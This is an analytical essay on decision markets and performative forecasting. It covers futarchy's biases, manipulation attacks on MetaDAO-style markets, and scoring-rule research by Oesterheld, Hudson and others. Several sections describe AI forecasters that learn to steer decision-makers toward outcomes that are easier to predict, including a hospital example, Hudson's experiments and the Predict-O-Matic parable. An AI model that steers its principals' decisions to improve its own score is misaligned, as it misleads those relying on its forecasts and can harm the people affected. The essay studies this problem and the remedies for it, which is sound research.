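The problem can persist even if the prices alone determine the decision, as Dynomight showed with a two-coin example. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise always lands tails. The coin with the higher price is flipped, and its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads. Bets on the other coin are refunded.

Coin A is slightly better, but contracts on coin B are worth more if traders may find out whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, the contract's price will rise, the bet will count and the buyer will get $1. If it always lands tails, the price will fall and the buyer will get a refund.

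Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this market with a promise to reveal coin B's type 24 hours before the close. B's price rose to about 90%. Dynomight acknowledged that the final prices were still correct, because by then everyone knew B's type. Only someone who acted on the earlier prices would have made a mistake.

Dynomight then changed the timing. Each day, a random number from 1 to 30 decides what happens. On a 1 the market closes immediately, on a 2 everyone learns coin B's type, and on any other number nothing happens. The market is equally likely to close before or after the news. A bet on B counts if the market closes first, or if the news comes first and is good, so before any news a contract on B is worth

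0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.74,

or 74 cents. If the market closes that day, it picks B over the better coin. The loss is only one percentage point here, but by the same formula B would beat A whenever its chance of landing heads was above about 43%.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that the prices are badly biased in both versions. He argues that the bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price and before somebody decides. He proposes opening a separate market just before each time a decision could be made, with "wait" as one of the options. A bet on B then counts only if B is chosen immediately, before anyone learns more, so it is worth 59 cents.

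The decision-maker's private knowledge can cause the same bias. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* recommends either telling traders what the decision-maker knows or letting people with that knowledge trade. Since the official shouldn't bet on her own answer, she would have to publish what she knows before trading closes.

Dynomight also proved that no payment formula can fix the problem if the organiser always refunds bets when the final price is below some threshold. Under any formula, two traders who disagree only about what would happen in the refunded cases expect the same payment for the same bid. The argument closely resembles that of Chen and colleagues, whose remedy works because it gives every action some chance of being chosen.

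### A bronze bull in Times Square

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias remains even when prices determine the decision and nobody has a trick coin. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. Traders might expect the market to approve something so wasteful only if the economy is strong. Approval would then be a sign of a strong economy, so contracts conditional on approval would be worth more.

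Suppose national welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, both are equally likely, and the bull costs 1. If the market approves the bull 70% of the time in good times and 30% of the time in bad times, expected welfare is

- 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 − 1 = 84 if it approves
- 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65 if it rejects.

The bull wins by 19 points even though everyone knows it does harm.

The essay's weak point is that it assumes the 70% instead of deriving it from how people trade. If visible prices fix the decision, a trader learns nothing about the economy from approval that she can't already see from the prices. The bias therefore requires trades that are still to come, which is the same order of events as in Hanson's argument. A reader of Dynomight's post similarly argued that once an option is close to winning, bets on it are likely to count, so anyone who knows that it is overpriced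 has a good reason to sell. Both replies depend on informed traders with enough money in the final minutes, so the superstition about bulls could well survive in a thin market.

Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a market would otherwise accept. A reader pointed out that this helps only if traders can bet on the random cases alone. In the essay's similar calculation for decisions made by a coin flip, the bull's lead falls only from 19 points to 18 if 5% of decisions are random but all bets count as usual.

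If bets count only when the decision is made at random, prices should show real effects, but manipulating them becomes cheap. In the essay's example, 1% of decisions are random, and officials follow the higher price in 80% of the rest. A bad contractor could afford to risk nearly 160 times the contract's value to keep its price up, because its bets would count only one time in 200. The dam contractor and the unaudited questions pose the same problem.

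For traders with no outside stake, Chen and colleagues' rule both rewards knowledge of causes and lets people act on it, so the essay goes too far in concluding that no payment rule can do both. The rule divides each payment by the probability of the action taken, which removes the link between the decision and the state of the economy. This also multiplies a manipulator's losses and the rewards for opposing him. But honest traders need enough money to bet against him, and the government must be willing to build the bull if the random draw selects it.

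### Decision markets in practice

*An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets* (ElKashef, 2023) tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants received private clues and traded first on a single urn, then in decision markets with two urns and several rules for choosing between them. The final prices depended mainly on the clues, so the markets did combine what participants knew. How they combined it depended on whether the decision rule rewarded honesty, as the theory predicts. Two earlier sets of experiments, however, had pointed to problems with combining information.

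Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, replaced the people with simple learning programs, each of which had only part of the information. When every action had some chance of being chosen and the payments were scaled to match, the programs quickly learned to report accurately, and together they learned as efficiently as a single program with all the information. When the best-looking action was always chosen, they learned to manipulate each other, but the decisions were often surprisingly good. Dishonest forecasts may therefore harm decisions less than the worked example suggests, at least in a simulation where no forecaster has a stake in which action is chosen.

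Manifold's users also played rock-paper-scissors by decision market. Their opponent, a user called Tumbles, committed to each move in advance. Traders then bet on whether they would win the series if they played rock, paper or scissors, and the option with the highest price became their move. They won 4–3. Tumbles could trade early in each round, which made winning harder, but two players choosing at random would also often finish 4–3.

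Organisations have been slow to try decision markets. Hanson (2026), in *My Best Idea*, blames the politics of how organisations make decisions, though he notes that some trials have begun in the last few years. Weidener and Shilina (2025), in *Futarchy in decentralized science*, also cite institutional inertia and the difficulty of defining a suitable measure of success.

Most of the activity is in cryptocurrency. Projects such as MetaDAO let traders price the project's token in two markets, one conditional on a proposal passing and the other on it failing. The project adopts the proposal if the price in the first market is sufficiently higher. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* concedes that this may suit such projects, because a token's value depends so much on confidence. For example, if traders believe that building a bronze bull will raise the token's price, building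 it may do so.

But a proposal's author can also try to raise the "pass" price without making the project more valuable. Suppose a proposal would pay its author $1 million from the project's funds. He could buy $4 million worth of tokens in the "pass" market at 5% above their value. If the proposal passes, he has overpaid by $200,000 and received $1 million. If it fails, he gets a refund. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several attacks on the gap between the two prices and concludes that a secure system needs people to review proposals before trading begins.

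A rising token price wouldn't show that the markets had chosen well, because nobody sees what the token would have been worth under the opposite decision. Hanson's random rejections would provide a fair comparison, but if a project's markets approved 100 proposals a year, only about five of those would be rejected at random, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

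## What if the forecast changes the judge's answer or the world?

A project's token may rise in value because traders expect it to rise. Traders' expectations can also influence an official's verdict if she looks at the market price before she answers. Researchers call a prediction performative when publishing it changes the probability of the predicted outcome.

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only when the forecaster can't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

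### A judge who leans on the price

Suppose the official looks at the price of the question she is answering. If the price is p dollars, she approves the plan with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, which ranges from 20% at a price of zero to 80% at a price of $1. The only price that matches the probability of approval it produces is 50 cents, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Now let a single forecaster supply the price, and penalise him by Brier's rule. If he reports p, his expected penalty is

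0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p².

The forecaster's expected penalty is highest, at 0.25, when he honestly reports 50%, and lowest, at 0.20, when he reports zero or 100%. He can therefore do best by forecasting certain approval, even though he knows the judge will then approve only 80% of the time. The 20-point error adds 0.04 to his expected penalty, but her answer is also easier to predict, which reduces the penalty by 0.09. He has no stake in the plan, so he is indifferent between forecasting certain approval and certain rejection.

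Small traders would push the price the other way. If Yes trades at 70 cents, the official has a 62% chance of approving, so a trader whose order barely moves the price should sell. At 62 cents the contract is worth about 57, so selling is still profitable, and traders keep selling until the price nears 50. If Yes starts at 30 cents, it is worth 38, so traders buy.

A small trader would lose by copying the lone forecaster. If everyone else reports 50% and a trader whose report makes up 1% of the price reports 100%, she moves the price by only half a percentage point. Her expected penalty roughly doubles, from 0.25 to 0.50.

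Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove a general version of this. In their model, the price is the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by each trader's share of the money. Let s be the slope of the judge's response, here 0.6. Under Brier's rule, a trader with share w ends up at most

w × s × ½

away from the true probability. With 20 traders who each have 5%, that is 1.5 percentage points. This is a further argument for capping traders' influence, but the theorem assumes that every trader knows how the judge responds to prices. It also treats traders as acting separately. Twenty copies of one AI model might all find the same reason to exaggerate, and then behave like one large trader.

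A thin market may have only one trader. Under Hanson's rule with b at $100, a trader who finds Yes at 50 cents makes the most by buying until the price reaches about 84 cents. The official then approves with probability 70%, and the trader expects to make $2.80. If a second trader arrives before the official looks at the price, they could profit by selling at 84 cents.

### How wrong is the best-paid forecast?

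Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that the forecaster still believes it after making it. They prove that no strictly proper scoring rule always gives such a forecast the highest expected score, even when there is only one fixed point.

The proof uses a judge who almost copies the forecast. If she copied it completely, every forecast would come true, and a confident one would get the best score. Because she copies it slightly less than completely, the confident forecast is slightly wrong but still scores higher than the honest one. A further theorem shows that if the judge's response to the forecast is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the chance that the highest-scoring forecast is honest is zero, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty.

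The size of the error depends on how strongly the judge responds. For a yes-or-no question under Brier's rule, the best-paid forecast p differs from the resulting probability f(p) by at most

s × |p − ½|.

The error is thus at most 5 percentage points for a judge with a slope of 0.1, and at most 25 for one with a slope of 0.5. In simulations with straight-line responses, errors reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5. The logarithmic rule has a smaller maximum error, about 11 points at a slope of 0.5.

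An organiser who knows the steepest possible slope can design a rule that makes the error on yes-or-no questions as small as she likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee must penalise some mistakes enormously more than others of the same size. In their example, a rule pays an expert millions of dollars near a forecast of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. An AI model trained on such a rule might forecast well near two-thirds and badly near one-half.

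With three or more outcomes, such as approving the plan, rejecting it or sending it back for changes, no proper scoring rule gives the guarantee. Some error remains, and it grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence when that influence is small. In 948 simulations with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-paid forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as being 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another.

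These toy simulations use randomly generated responses and no real forecasters. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that don't in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Chan's analysis covers only particular kinds of response.

How developers train an AI forecaster may matter as much as the scoring rule. One method adjusts each forecast towards what happened, without giving the forecast credit for having caused it. In the dam example, this would move a forecast of 70% to 62%, then towards 57%, just as small traders move the price. Reinforcement learning that favours whichever forecasts scored best would instead find zero or 100%. Even the first method can go wrong if developers try several training set-ups and keep the one with the best total score, since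 that selects for forecasters that influence events. (Hubinger wanted a myopic trader for related reasons.)

### Several prices that all come true

A second official gives little weight to a price near 50 cents but trusts one far from it. She approves with probability 10% when the price is 30 cents or less and 90% when it is 70 cents or more, and the probability rises linearly in between.

| Price of Yes | Chance that she approves | What small traders do |
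|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 10% | Nothing |
| 40 cents | 30% | Sell |
| 50 cents | 50% | Nothing |
| 60 cents | 70% | Buy |
| 90 cents | 90% | Nothing |

Prices of 10, 50 and 90 cents are all consistent, but traders will keep the price only at 10 or 90. At 50 cents, the slightest movement gives them a reason to push further in the same direction. Since Hanson's market maker opens at 50 cents, the first trade could determine what happens to the plan. With b at $100, the contractor could move the price to 52 cents for about $4, and the other traders would then have reason to push it to 90.

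A lone forecaster also avoids reporting 50%, because his expected penalty is 0.25 there and only 0.09 at 10% or 90%. Either of those forecasts is accurate once he reports it, so he isn't lying, but he has chosen the judge's answer. Brier's rule penalizes the two equally, so any small preference of his own could decide which he reports. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw money accordingly. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published, but the bank's chance of a run would depend on which one the AI chose.

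Whether any of these prices is the judge's own view depends on how she uses them. The first official's rule, 0.2 + 0.6p, is what one would get if she gave the price a weight of 60% and her own opinion, a 50% chance of approving, a weight of 40%. In general, if she would approve with probability v without the price, and gives the price a weight of w, her chance of approving is

(1 − w)v + wp.

This equals p only when p = v, for any weight w below 1. Relying on the price therefore doesn't move the consistent price away from her own view, but it does weaken traders' incentive to correct the price. If the price is 20 cents too high, selling earns 8 cents a contract when w is 60% and only 1 cent when it is 95%. Refunds on unaudited questions reduce this profit further.

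The same calculation shows that she can't learn anything about dams from this price, because even a hydrologist who knows the plan is unsafe earns the most by forecasting v. She has to learn about dams in another way, such as from evidence or the prices of subquestions.

The consistent prices don't reveal what the second official would think on her own. Traders who agree that the plan is unsafe might settle on 10 cents for that reason, much as supporters of self-resolving markets hope, but 90 cents would be just as stable.

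### How much do people follow a price?

The evidence for this comes mostly from related settings. The random bets in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment had lasting effects, perhaps because traders partly believed the prices, but the traders may also have been paying little attention. Ethereum's software maintainers changed only a few of the AI-generated weights they reviewed. They may have deferred to the AI, or they may have found the other weights reasonable.

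Van Nostrand didn't change her verdicts when she saw the forecasts, but she had already made up her mind. An official who sees the price before deciding has no verdict to defend, so it would be sensible to have officials write down a provisional answer first.

None of this gives a slope for a real judge. An organiser could estimate one by showing her the price in a random half of audits, hiding it in the rest, and comparing her answers. If the price doesn't influence her, she should approve plans priced at 90 cents about as often in both halves.

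A market can also change an event without persuading anyone of anything. On 30 October 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase held a call with analysts about its quarterly results. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that users of Kalshi and Polymarket had bet $84,000 on which words people would say during the call. Just before it ended, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been "tracking the prediction market about what Coinbase will say", and then listed "Bitcoin, Ethereum, Blockchain, Staking and Web3" so that they would be said during the call, according to Coinbase's *Q3 25 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

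Armstrong made every word on his list resolve Yes, whatever its price, so he wasn't following the prices. But he could change the result in one sentence with almost no effort, and so could a judge. Opening a market on a spillway can change what an official says about it, but not how strong it is.

### Rival forecasters and a hospital ward

One way to remove a forecast's influence is to ask for a separate forecast for each way people might react to it. *Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, develops this idea.

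The paper's example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One kind of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast can be right for these patients, because any forecast above 70% lowers their risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. Under Brier's rule, a forecast of exactly 70% pays the most on average, so these patients get no extra care and 90% of them die.

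The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without. An honest forecaster would say 20% with the care and 90% without it. The hospital would then provide the care, and his expected penalty would be 0.16. But if he claims that the care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it, and his expected penalty falls to 0.09. His lie again makes the outcome more predictable, and it goes unpenalized because nobody receives the care.

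Hudson's remedy is the relative payment described in the last section, which depends only on how much better a forecaster scores than the others. An easily predicted patient improves everyone's score equally, so no forecaster gains by steering the hospital towards one. Two forecasters might both claim that the risk with extra care is 95% when they believe it is 20%. If either switches to 20%, the hospital provides the care, and that forecaster expects to beat the other by (0.95 − 0.20)², or about 0.56.

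The main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. It guarantees that the organiser chooses the best action and that the forecasts for that action are honest. She can average the forecasts, instead of using the most favourable one for each action, if there are exactly two forecasters and her preferences meet a standard consistency condition. If she averages three or more, the forecasters might all underrate the best action so badly that no single one of them could get it chosen by forecasting honestly.

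The theorem doesn't guarantee honest forecasts about actions that the organiser won't take. She can get those too by choosing at random among several actions, leaving out the disastrous ones. This improves on Chen and colleagues' remedy, which gives every action some chance of being chosen. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of relative payment works. Honest forecasts of this kind are therefore unlikely unless developers deliberately build in such payments.

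Hudson tested the method on small models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision-maker tended to choose the action with the best forecast, and training rewarded the models for any influence they had on that choice. Under ordinary scoring, the models became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all actions rose and then dropped sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Under relative scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the quality of the decisions improved.

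In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Relative scoring between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced steering more, and faster, than removing the reward for it. This is encouraging for developers who discover the problem late. But the forecasters had little or no private evidence, and Hudson lists unequal information and real-world data as topics for future work.

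Equally well-informed forecasters also earn nothing on average under this scheme, since one's gain is another's loss. This doesn't matter for training AI models, but human experts would need a separate fee for their research.

The method suits questions about the dam better than questions about the official. Forecasters can predict whether the spillway would survive if she approves the plan, but assuming her approval is no use for predicting whether she will approve it, because the assumption already gives the answer. The nearest equivalent would be to forecast her answer for each price she might see, and for the case where she sees no price.

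### Hiding the price from the judge

Forecasting what the judge would say if she hadn't seen the price is an older approach. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, most earlier work on AI forecasters tried to remove the forecasters' influence altogether, for example by having them predict hypothetical worlds that their forecasts can't affect.

In a self-consulting market, the organiser could hide the price whenever the official audits a question. Bets count only in audits, so traders would be forecasting the answer she gives without seeing the price. The first official's chance of approving would be 50% whatever anyone reported, so the lone forecaster would do best to report 50%. The second official's case would have one consistent price instead of three.

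But if the organiser hides every price, the market loses its purpose. The traders then forecast the unaided opinion of an official with no training in hydrology, and the organiser would apply that opinion to every plan she doesn't audit.

A better compromise would be to hide only the price of the question she is answering and show her the prices of its subquestions. She could then still learn from the price on the flood question when she decides about the plan. Traders on the flood question are paid according to her answer about the flood, so they gain nothing by influencing her decision on the plan unless they have also bet on that. She would lose little by not seeing the plan's own price, because for a judge like the first official, that price reveals only what she would have said anyway. Van Nostrand's trial similarly hid the forecasts from her.

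This doesn't prevent longer loops, in which wrong prices on two subquestions support each other, as Shah's two wrong sums did. The judge may also hear the hidden price from a colleague, especially if trading lasts for weeks.

Hiding a forecast can do far more harm when the forecast is about the world. Suppose a market predicts how many townspeople would drown if nobody read the forecast. A prediction of 200 deaths is a very useful warning, and it should turn out wrong because people leave. But bets on the hypothetical case can settle only if the authority sometimes withholds the warning, which endangers people in a way that auditing the official's opinion does not.

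### The Predict-O-Matic

In Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (on LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* page), a machine answers everyone's questions about the future. An intern at the company that makes it objects that stocks will rise if the machine predicts it, and that many people will vote according to its predictions. When several predictions would each come true if the machine made them, its choice affects what happens. The intern's superior suggests that it could choose at random, but the intern doesn't think chance should decide the fate of companies and nations.

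Accuracy rewards are worse than a coin toss in one respect, because they favour whichever future is easiest to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* mentions the extreme case of a dead person, who is more predictable than a living one.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that a machine would behave like this by default. It might have a detailed model of the world that includes a machine called Predict-O-Matic, without recognising that machine as itself. John_Maxwell also argued that a machine can't take its own prediction as given while it is still working the prediction out. Demski answered that the machine may already have a good, if inexact, estimate of what it will predict.

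Demski also described how the same result could arise without any such reasoning. A person might often ask the machine what they will do next, and then do it if they can see how. The first predictions are ordinary guesses. Following them makes the person's behavior slightly more regular, which makes the next predictions more accurate and easier to follow. The predictions end up self-fulfilling even though nobody set out to make them so.

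An official who consults a market every day could change in the same way. At first, she approves half of a certain kind of plan, and even an accurate price of 50 cents has an average Brier penalty of 0.25. A few years later, she almost always approves when the price is high. The price for these plans is now 95 cents, she approves 95% of them, and the penalty has fallen to about 0.05. If she still approves only half of such plans when the organiser hides the price, the penalty has fallen because she mostly follows the price instead of using her own judgment. The traders have learned nothing new about that judgment, even though the audits appear to show that they understand her much better.
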